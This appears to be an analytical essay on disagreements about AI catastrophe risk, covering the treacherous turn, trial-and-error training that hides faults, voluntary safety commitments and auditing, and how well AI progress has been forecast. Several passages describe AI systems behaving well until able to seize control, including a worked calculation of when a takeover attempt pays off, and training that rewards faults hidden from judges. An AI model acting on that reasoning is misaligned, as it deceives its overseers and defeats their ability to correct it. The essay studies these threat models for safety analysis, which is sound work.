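Yudkowsky's argument does not address safety rules written long before an emergency. A person who writes such a rule doesn't look frightened, and people who follow it later can say they are only doing what it requires. An AI company could decide now which test result will make it stop. If developers obey such rules even when stopping is expensive and the result is disputed, that will be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If they rewrite the rules as the results come in, that will support his view.

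### A system that waits

The treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, is a reason to fear that the first serious failure will be fatal. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described how the good behaviour could add to the danger. As the system passes its tests, its developers trust it with more and treat its good record as a reason to build a stronger version.

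Suppose an AI system values staying in service at 8, taking control at 10 and getting caught at 0. It would then do better to keep behaving well until its chance of successfully taking control rises above 80%. If it judges its chances accurately and tries as soon as they pass that level, the attempt will succeed about four times in five, and in most cases the developers would have had no earlier failure to learn from.

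A system that overestimates its chances by 30 percentage points will try to take control when its real chance is only 50%, and half the time the developers will catch it and survive. A greedier system also gives more warning. If it values control at 80 instead of 10, it will try at a one-in-ten chance and will probably fail. Rohin Shah expects small deceptions before large ones, which is plausible if the first systems that try to deceive people are clumsy or impatient. Bostrom's scenario requires a system that is patient and judges its own strength well. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee clumsy attempts, but it makes them more likely, because the first systems able to think of deceiving their developers may not be good at it.

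Ordinary testing can't show whether a system is trustworthy or is behaving well only until it can seize control. If both kinds of system would pass a test 99% of the time, passing it is no evidence either way. Researchers would need a test that the system didn't recognise as one, or a way to inspect its aims directly. Serious but failed attempts by weak systems to escape or seize control, such as planting the security flaw that Shah said would change his mind, would be evidence against the treacherous turn. They would be alarming, but they would show that developers can get a warning and survive it.

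### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) extended the argument beyond systems that deceive on purpose. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thought this worked well, and that people would probably survive if it worked for AI. Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers complain about, even without help from a safety movement. So he looked for ways people might never see the fault.

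In his simplest example, a software executive worried about errors pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on the office dashboard and cuts their pay when more appear. Some developers will repair faults, but others will remove the messages and let the program fail silently. The dashboard will then show fewer errors while customers have the same trouble as before. This can happen without anyone cheating deliberately, because changes that hide errors earn a bonus just like changes that fix them.

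Wentworth argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same flaw. People judge a system's behaviour, and developers train it to do more of what the judges like. This corrects mistakes that the judges notice, but it can also reward behaviour that only looks good to them, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people overlook. Wentworth thought this could happen even with systems too weak to plan a deception. He thought one of the most likely routes to disaster was that a company would see some problems early, train the system until they were no longer visible, and believe it had solved them.

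In other cases nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagined asking a future AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. It works perfectly, and he shares the plans online. He never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb, so the AI doesn't mention it. Testing the generator as a power source would not reveal the danger. Leaded petrol was a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory trial could not show what decades of use would do to people's brains.

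Asking an AI for advice may not solve the problem. Wentworth described a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder out of dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser says the powder will explode, while another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and he would have to mix explosives to find out. Developers could be in the same position if two AI systems disagreed about a danger that no human understood.

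Wentworth, drawing on Christiano, also argued that trial and error fails when nobody can measure the results quickly. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work, but can't learn the same way whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. An AI trained on what people can measure may therefore become very good at making them feel informed or safe, whether or not they are.

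One objection is that companies have always given people reasons to hide problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth's answer was that people in the twentieth century could not easily wipe themselves out. That explains why past survival is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that hidden faults in AI will be catastrophic. His advice to concentrate on cases where trial and error fails doesn't show this either, because if people will survive the other cases anyway, the advice makes sense even if those cases are very unlikely.

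*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), by a researcher whose proposal Wentworth had challenged, is more hopeful. It considers whether developers could start with a moderately powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it in careful steps until it accepts correction fully. The researcher still thought that trying to build a superintelligence of that kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

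Developers can test part of Wentworth's argument now by training a system to stop some bad behaviour, then looking for that behaviour with a method they did not use in training. If the behaviour is usually gone, training removes faults rather than just hiding them. This would reassure people about faults they already know to look for. It would do little about the fusion generator, because someone still has to think to ask about the danger.

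### Patching and redeploying

Developers can also see a problem clearly and still choose the easy fix, as Bergal understood MIRI's researchers to expect. A company that releases a product early keeps the extra revenue, while customers and strangers bear much of the harm if the fix fails. Shah replied that developers have a self-interested reason to be careful, since they would die in a catastrophe too. But engineers form their habits on ordinary faults, and his argument is much weaker there because developers don't expect a flaw in, say, an image generator to kill them.

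A reader raised image generators with Shah to show how such habits develop. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network improves by making each picture convincing, but it may never learn to draw some kinds of picture. Other methods covered the full range of images better, but their pictures looked worse, and researchers were trying to improve picture quality.

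Shah replied that perhaps people only wanted good pictures, in which case it was sensible to accept less variety and there was no serious fault to fix. The reader was worried about the years before anyone noticed what was missing, when someone could have used the method believing it covered everything. For example, a hospital could have used it to generate practice scans for training doctors without realising that it never produced a rare kind of tumour, because nothing in the scans would have revealed the omission.

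The reader feared the same thing would happen with a much more capable system. A researcher would see something odd in an experiment, remark that it's funny, and publish anyway. Later someone else would run the same method with a thousand times the computing power, and the resulting system would kill everyone. Or it would do limited damage, people would patch it, and the next increase in computing power would be fatal.

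According to the accident report, the engineers of the Uber test car had a safety reason for their workaround. The car sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and they feared it would brake or swerve dangerously in response. So they made it delay planned braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. This reduced the danger from false alarms but increased the danger from real emergencies. The habit of patching is harder to remove because people who do it are not always careless and may believe the patch is the safe choice.

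Gleave offered some evidence on the other side. He thought self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, despite the AI field's general neglect of reliability, because everyone could see the risks. If he is right, developers are most likely to settle for a patch when the harm is hidden, delayed or borne by someone else. Cases in which companies gave up revenue to fix the cause of a fault, even though a patch would have satisfied their customers, would count against MIRI's view, provided the fault had not returned in another form. Researchers can now look for such cases in how AI companies have handled faults in their own models.

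### A field without a theory

Careful researchers with good intentions might still fail because they don't know enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which concludes that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers who design bridges or nuclear reactors have theories that let them calculate how close a design is to failure. AI developers choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't read the system's aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy. They argue that developers would have no second chance if they made a mistake with the first system capable of killing everyone, and that they would understand that system far less than engineers understand a reactor.

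Older fields also lacked this understanding at first. Gleave pointed out that even in aeronautical engineering, which has very high standards, early systems have accidents. Engineers learned much of what they know by studying failures they survived. AI researchers can do the same only if mild failures come before severe ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that there is a strong chance nobody will know how close dangerous AI systems are until it is too late for countries to act together. They therefore want governments to act while the timing is still uncertain.

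One participant in the discussion of trial and error agreed that developers have to get the first really dangerous system right, but said this doesn't mean they can learn nothing from experiments on weaker ones. An error on a new aircraft's first flight can kill the crew, but the designers can test its wings in a wind tunnel beforehand. The disagreement is then over how closely weak AI systems resemble dangerous ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to differ in the ways that matter most.

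Ben Garfinkel questioned an older version of the pessimists' case several years before the book. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes his point that developers already train systems to do subtle things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters. He asked why human preferences should be different. His examples show that developers can get useful behaviour without a full theory of how it arises. But a system can learn what people want without adopting it as a goal, and a more capable system, unlike a helicopter program, might behave differently when it detects that nobody is checking.

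Developers might also get help from AI itself. *Success without dignity* describes a future in which people avoid catastrophe by first making AI of roughly human ability safe, then dealing with misaligned systems elsewhere and keeping AI safe as it becomes more capable. In that future, humans wouldn't have to understand superhuman AI on their own. Critics of such plans reply that nobody knows how hard the remaining problem is, that the method is untried, and that a failure could kill everyone. A trustworthy AI assistant would help a lot, but developers would first have to know that it was trustworthy.

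The claim that the field lacks understanding is easier to test than the claim that everyone will die. Before training a new system, researchers could write down how they expect it to behave in situations unlike its training, including ones where it could gain by deceiving them, and explain why. If their predictions were right for one generation of systems after another, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much weaker case. Good scores on familiar tests would not be enough, because developers can get those by trial and error without understanding why the system works.

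## Views in between, and what depends on the disagreement

Some people expect researchers and companies to be careful only under certain conditions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, thinks company leaders will wait when they understand a danger and go ahead when they don't. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at the AI company Anthropic, thinks companies can act carefully if they and governments organise it beforehand.

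### Problems that leaders can and cannot recognise

In November 2025 Dai divided safety problems into legible and illegible ones. Company leaders and governments can easily recognise and understand a legible problem, such as a chatbot that teaches a novice to make nerve gas. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a shared blind spot. Dai's own examples of illegible problems are mostly philosophical. He worries, for instance, that AI systems will be bad at philosophy when people begin to rely on their advice, and that power over AI will corrupt whoever holds it. He admitted that legibility is a matter of degree.

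Dai argued that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem looks unsolved, and that governments are unlikely to let them. Leaders may well deploy it despite an illegible problem, because they don't know that anything is wrong. Solving the legible problem therefore removes the reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time to work on the illegible one. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may do little to prevent catastrophe, or may even make it more likely. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait. Few people do this work, since researchers and funders tend to overlook the same problems that leaders do.

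Suppose a planned system has a legible flaw that will take six years to fix and an illegible one that will take five. If leaders wait until the legible flaw is fixed, researchers have time to fix both. If extra funding cuts the six years to three, leaders will deploy the system when the illegible flaw still needs two years of work. But if leaders would deploy after three years regardless, the same funding doesn't bring deployment forward, and it leaves the system with one flaw instead of two. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if leaders delay deployment until the dangers they understand are fixed, which is roughly what Rohin Shah expected of them in 2019.

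Many of Dai's readers doubted that leaders are so patient. One pointed out that researchers had not solved well-known alignment problems and that no powerful person was trying to halt development. The reader cited Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader thought competition would push leaders to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third expected investors to replace any leader who slowed down. The Grok contract is weak evidence about how people would respond to a catastrophic risk, since an offensive chatbot can't kill everyone, but it shows that a customer may sign a contract despite a widely known fault. Dai agreed that markets were a problem and thought governments would have to override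 them through regulation or international agreements.

In Dai's argument, leaders also respond to whether a problem looks solved, so a convincing patch would end their wait just as a real solution would. One reader feared that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. The reader's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. John Wentworth suspected that this training method hides faults from the people who judge a system's behaviour.

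Dai himself raised the objection, on behalf of Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. For example, they might learn how to oversee superhuman systems by first making current models behave. Dai replied that there may be still less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on.

Another reader suspected that some problems stay illegible because they aren't dangerous. If people have tried for years to explain how a problem would lead to catastrophe and nobody has succeeded, perhaps it wouldn't. That is a fair reason to give the problem less weight, but only if people have tried, because a field that had overlooked the problem would also have produced no explanation.

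The disagreement may be mostly about which problems people will recognize without help. According to one reader, researchers who work on practical safety problems expect those problems to become obvious to everyone as AI improves, so they want solutions ready by then. Dai doubts that leaders will recognize the philosophical problems in time.

### Deciding in advance

Karnofsky rejected the view that, by default, people will almost certainly fail to avoid an AI takeover. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he said that on this view, avoiding a takeover is like starting a company, which nobody does without a plan and several deliberate successes. He thought humanity had a reasonable chance of avoiding one even without much more effort, and looked for measures that would improve the odds.

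One such measure is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if they are not ready. Karnofsky called the capability a tripwire. In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if it could guide a malicious person with a college education but no special expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggested that the limit could be a chance of success above 10% for such a person with $50,000 and six months. The company could then release the model only in a form that reliably refused to help, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

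The most direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and compare how often they made the weapon with and without the model, but nobody could safely run it. Researchers can instead have people work with a harmless germ that is about as difficult to handle, though these studies are slow and expensive. They can also ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close.

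People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it next year can expect the protections to start then, and those who think it will never arrive can expect to do little beyond testing. The commitment also gives a company's staff a list of things to finish before a certain kind of model exists.

But a commitment can only cover a danger that someone has already thought of, so tripwires suit Dai's legible problems much better than his illegible ones. Karnofsky acknowledged that the most important risks might be ones nobody had considered. Some protections would help even against unforeseen risks, since strong security makes a model harder to steal whatever the thief wants it for. Karnofsky also thought commitments were a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky,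 2024) later proposed six capabilities that might deserve advance commitments.

In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a critic imagined commitments people might have written in 2020, telling companies to pause if an AI's behavior looked deceptive or if it pretended to be aligned. The critic argued that models had since met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause now. Shah examined similar examples and thought most were unlike the danger he feared. A condition as loose as "looks deceptive" allows both readings. A test with a fixed pass mark would leave less room for argument, though a company could still choose an easy test or change the mark.

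Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to hold companies back from large profits for long. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he wanted companies to try out the commitments first, outside auditors to check them, and governments to eventually make the practical ones law. He also allowed for an escape clause that let a company drop its commitment if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

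By 2026 Karnofsky had concluded that a company should not promise to pause alone. He led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy that removed the old version's implied promise (Anthropic 2026), and he gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had once imagined a single point at which risk became unacceptable and a company could stop and warn others. He now saw a wide "grey zone" in which developers can no longer show that the risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic had added protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a good deal of research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would take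 advantage of the pause.

He also thought the promise had made it harder to assess risk honestly. Anthropic might have to stop work if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so they were under great pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky didn't believe they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, lists this incentive among the company's own reasons for the change. Karnofsky has an interest in defending his employer's decision, but his account of the pressure does not flatter the company. One would also expect such pressure whenever the people who run a test stand to lose heavily from a bad result.

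He now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, regular reports on how much risk the company's models pose, and review by outsiders. This gives a company more freedom to adapt, but also to do nothing. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anyone who relied on that description has good reason to trust the company's next promise less.

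### Rules or inspectors

Shah had reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic changed its policy. He told 80,000 Hours that a company can always get out of a promise it made in a blog post, and that keeping the promise may be a mistake anyway. A few years earlier, for example, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with safety research. Many now want to remove that writing because a model might learn from it how to act like a malicious AI or evade its developers' precautions. A company that had promised to include the writing would now be doing something its own safety researchers thought harmful.

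Shah prefers outside auditors to fixed rules. The auditors would know the subject well, spend a lot of time inside a company, and publish what they find. A fixed rule can't be adjusted to new evidence, and he expects clever people under pressure to find a way around it. An expert can notice when a company follows the letter of a rule but misses its purpose. When Rob Wiblin compared this approach to the way central banks supervise commercial banks, with specialists in constant contact with each bank, Shah said it was almost exactly what he wanted. Until governments are willing to supervise AI companies this way, he favours detailed public scorecards that rank the companies on safety.

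Auditors would help most with seeing and understanding a problem. They could not fix it or delay a release unless someone gave them that power. Shah's own team at Google DeepMind can likewise advise against releasing a model, but the chief executive can overrule it. Giving auditors access also carries risks, since an auditor with weak computer security could leak details about biological weapons or the company's methods. Shah thought these risks were reasons to be careful about what a company shares, but he still wanted outsiders to have substantial access.

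Shah trusts researchers to notice and correct problems, but he also wants people to watch them. These views are compatible because his optimism is about how likely catastrophe is, and he has never claimed that companies need no supervision. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, he would be shocked if none of the resulting problems needed governments to act.

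### Where the positions part

People with very different forecasts disagree about four things:

- Whether progress is gradual. Shah expects it to be, and Karnofsky's tripwires need it to be gradual enough for a test to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Gradual progress may still be too fast for the people who have to respond. Christiano, one of the relative optimists of 2019, argued in a series of lectures in 2026 that AI capabilities would probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, according to 80,000 Hours.
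- Whether mild failures come before severe ones. Shah expects clumsy deceptions before dangerous ones, but a patient system of the kind Nick Bostrom described would not attempt any until it could win. In Dai's account, there may be early failures that leaders don't recognise.
- Whether developers fix the cause of a failure. Shah expects them to, while MIRI's researchers expect patches. Wentworth expects some developers to patch a fault and sincerely believe they have fixed it.
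- Whether anyone holds back when it is expensive. Shah relied on developers' wish to stay alive, and Dai relies on leaders understanding the problem. Karnofsky did not believe in February 2026 that any frontier developer would slow down much on its own because of a voluntary policy.

Someone can accept the optimists' answer to three of these and still expect disaster because of the fourth.

### A worked example

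Shah's figures from 2019 show how much one disagreement can change the total risk. He told AI Impacts that there was roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe overall, and about 70% if progress was sudden. He did not say how likely sudden progress was, so suppose he gave it a 5% chance. If *p* is the chance of sudden progress, *s* the risk if progress is sudden and *g* the risk if it is gradual, then

total risk = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*g*.

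Sudden progress contributes 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The other 6.5 points come from the 95% of cases in which progress is gradual, so *g*, the risk in those cases, is 0.065 / 0.95, or about 6.8%. The table shows how the estimate changes if someone disagrees with Shah about the chance of sudden progress, *g*, or both.

| Chance of sudden progress | Risk if sudden | Risk if gradual | Total risk |
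|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 70% | 6.8% | 38% |
| 5% | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Disagreeing with Shah about either sudden progress or developers' caution is enough to more than triple the estimated risk. Someone who shares his confidence in developers but thinks sudden progress is as likely as not should put the total at about 38%. Someone who agrees with him about sudden progress but expects developers to patch faults and carry on might put the risk under gradual progress at 30%, for a total of about 32%.

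The sum illustrates the disagreement and does not estimate the actual risk. The 5%, 50% and 30% are assumptions, and Shah's figures were rough guesses. By "doom" he may not have meant quite the same outcome as the catastrophe in his overall estimate. If he had put the overall risk at 20% instead of 10%, the gradual risk would come out at about 17% instead of 6.8%. With a total risk of 10%, his figures allow at most a one-in-seven chance of sudden progress, even if gradual progress carried no risk (0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14).

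The people with totals of 38% and 32% are almost equally worried, but different evidence would reassure them. The one who fears sudden progress should look at how smoothly AI capabilities have improved. How well companies have repaired their faults is mostly relevant to the other person, who fears that companies will only patch them.

### What to work on, when to start, and whether to seek laws

If progress is gradual and developers fix the causes of faults, safety researchers can concentrate on the faults of current models and the next few. Shah expects the AI systems that speed up other AI research to speed up safety research too, so he sees little need to prepare for that acceleration now. He told 80,000 Hours that if he had to change careers, he would work on safety scorecards or on how governments can keep up with faster AI progress.

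People who expect a sudden jump, or a system that hides its aims, can't rely on learning what they need to know from the next model's faults. They have more reason to work on methods that must succeed the first time, such as ways to inspect a system's aims directly, even if no current model requires them. People who accept Dai's argument would spend less effort on faults that companies already want to fix and more on explaining neglected ones to leaders and the public.

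If developers understand a danger but won't give up much to avoid it, remedies that require less sacrifice may do more good than better explanations. One of Dai's readers thought powerful people already understood the alignment problem and ignored it because the obvious remedy, not building the system yet, meant giving up too much. Researchers who agree with that reader have a reason to share Christiano's aim of building safe systems that can compete with unsafe ones.

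The best time to start depends partly on whether early work will still be useful later. Shah's example of the training data shows that researchers can reverse their opinion within a few years. But some protections take a long time to build. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would have models valuable and dangerous enough to need protection from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection so soon without pausing development or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. A company that doesn't start such work until a model approaches the tripwire will be late, even if progress is gradual and everyone can see the danger.

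The argument for regulation is strongest if companies understand a danger but won't hold back alone. A law that binds every developer in a country removes some of the advantage of being reckless, though it may not bind developers elsewhere. Karnofsky has found that politicians are much more willing to require what companies already do, so he hopes voluntary measures will show which ones are practical. This is a reasonable way to spread good habits, but it is slow to produce a rule that no company has yet been willing to follow.

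The scientific evidence that Shah wants before any worldwide pause would help whichever side turned out to be right, so both sides have a reason to collect it. But in Karnofsky's grey zone, the evidence may stay inconclusive for years. During that time, companies could continue under a law that required proof of danger to stop them, but not under one that required proof of safety to proceed. People who trust developers to correct their mistakes will usually prefer to let them continue, because a pause would give up real benefits to avoid a danger that may not exist. People who expect the first serious failure to kill everyone will want proof of safety beforehand.

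## How well AI capabilities have been predicted

Holden Karnofsky's tripwires and Rohin Shah's short-range planning both assume that people can tell roughly what the next few AI models will be able to do. We can check that assumption against past forecasts. A forecaster might predict how fast AI will improve overall, when a model will gain a particular ability such as breaking into a company's network, or how a model will go wrong. Someone can do well at one of these and badly at the others. In 2016, for example, a researcher could have known that AI systems would cheat at their tasks without knowing whether a system trusted with serious work would arrive in 2020 or 2040.

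### The pace of progress

METR, a research non-profit in California, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

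Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

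METR plots the best models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling of the horizon takes up the same space. The points fall near a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* days, it should be *h* × 2^(*d*/*D*) after *d* days.

The forecast depends heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for each of three starting dates. It also estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The last column of the table extends each trend by a year from that model.

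| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

A careful forecaster could have defended any of these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the middle row came closest. The comparison is loose because METR had since added much longer tasks.

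Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering some by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR, 2026).

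The same proportional increase in task length may not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered much of the 3-to-30-minute range during 2024, so some of the rapid doubling since then may result from measuring progress by task length.

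By 2026 the best models were also reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could do so many of the hardest tasks that METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the rest would take them. In May it began warning readers that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

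Even people who knew the measure well had trouble forecasting with it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes their January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A month later, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, the researcher called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If the working-week figure from November is right, the outcome was near the top of the January range and well below the revised guess.

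### Tests and real work

A correct forecast of test results can still mislead people about what AI will do in practice. METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can mark. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them unrealistic, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR had acknowledged the first problem from the start. Its November update included tasks that require more judgement, including one in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

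Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The rate varied with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

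In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used such figures to argue that the popular charts are badly wrong. He estimated that AI could succeed 80% of the time on tasks up to about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's measure gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length was measured, because a company's own experts finish familiar work faster than METR's outside programmers would. METR had thought that difference might be as large as tenfold.

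A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If task lengths doubled every four months both on tests and in real work, models would do at work in twenty months what they do on tests now. That delay would matter to an investor but is short for a government trying to pass a law. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because real work at OpenAI improved more slowly between June and October than the charts implied. If he is right, people who plan by the charts will expect progress in real work too early, and their error will grow each year.

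People who worry about AI can overestimate its speed, as *AI 2027* did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published this scenario in April 2025, describing how AI might automate AI research and surpass humans within about three years. They graded it early in 2026 and published the results. The measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the pace they had described, though most of their other predictions were on schedule.

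Later that year METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. Its own team had not expected much acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up METR found put actual progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

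Mowshowitz and Naam reached different judgements partly because they compared different things. Naam compared the length of task that AI can reliably finish alone, while Mowshowitz compared how much faster research goes when people use AI. A company's research can speed up a lot even if its staff have to take over from the AI every 15 minutes. The measurement at Anthropic also has weaknesses, because METR relied on the company's own capability score and Anthropic withheld some of the evidence. Naam adds that part of the gain may have come from catching up with rivals and from higher spending.

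Each model was still only somewhat better than the last, so this was not the sudden jump that would refute Shah's argument. But the METR staff and Greenblatt, who follow AI progress professionally, were surprised as the pace of progress at a leading company doubled. Anyone who had counted on two years between a mild failure and a severe one might have had only one year.

### Particular abilities

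No one can tell from a trend in overall progress which ability will come next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 looking at a chart of speech recognition scores. They could have made a fair guess at the scores for 2015, but they could not have predicted from the chart that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

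Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who also works on safety, ran one of the best-known tests of such forecasts. In 2021 he commissioned predictions of AI performance on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students that he had helped to create. The best model at the time scored 6.9%, and the paper introducing MATH reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, 21% by 2023 and 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic.

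By June 2022 the best score on MATH was 50.3%. The forecasters had been wrong by about three years on a four-year forecast. They also expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, where the best model scored 68%. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, thought the platform had prevented people from entering wide enough ranges. That might explain the error on MMLU, but the participant was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have fallen outside their range.

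The other two results were closer to the forecasts. Video recognition improved slightly more than the forecasters expected, while image recognition improved less than they expected on a test using pictures altered to fool it. The sample is small, but it is discouraging for optimists because the forecasters underestimated what models could do and overestimated how reliable they would be.

Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that ordinary machine learning researchers would have done even worse, though nobody had recorded their predictions beforehand. A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute soon collected predictions from AI experts and compared them with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in general. Steinhardt checked the results in *AI forecasting two years in* and found that the experts had done fairly well for 2023, contrary to his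 expectation. But the institute later concluded that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test.

The institute has since asked a standing panel of experts to make monthly forecasts about AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

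That looks like an error of five years, but the test was small. It had 15 problems in the period that counted, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one more or fewer would have changed its score by almost seven percentage points. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The organisers also change the problems regularly, and a later set may be harder. The experts underestimated AI progress, but it is uncertain by how much.

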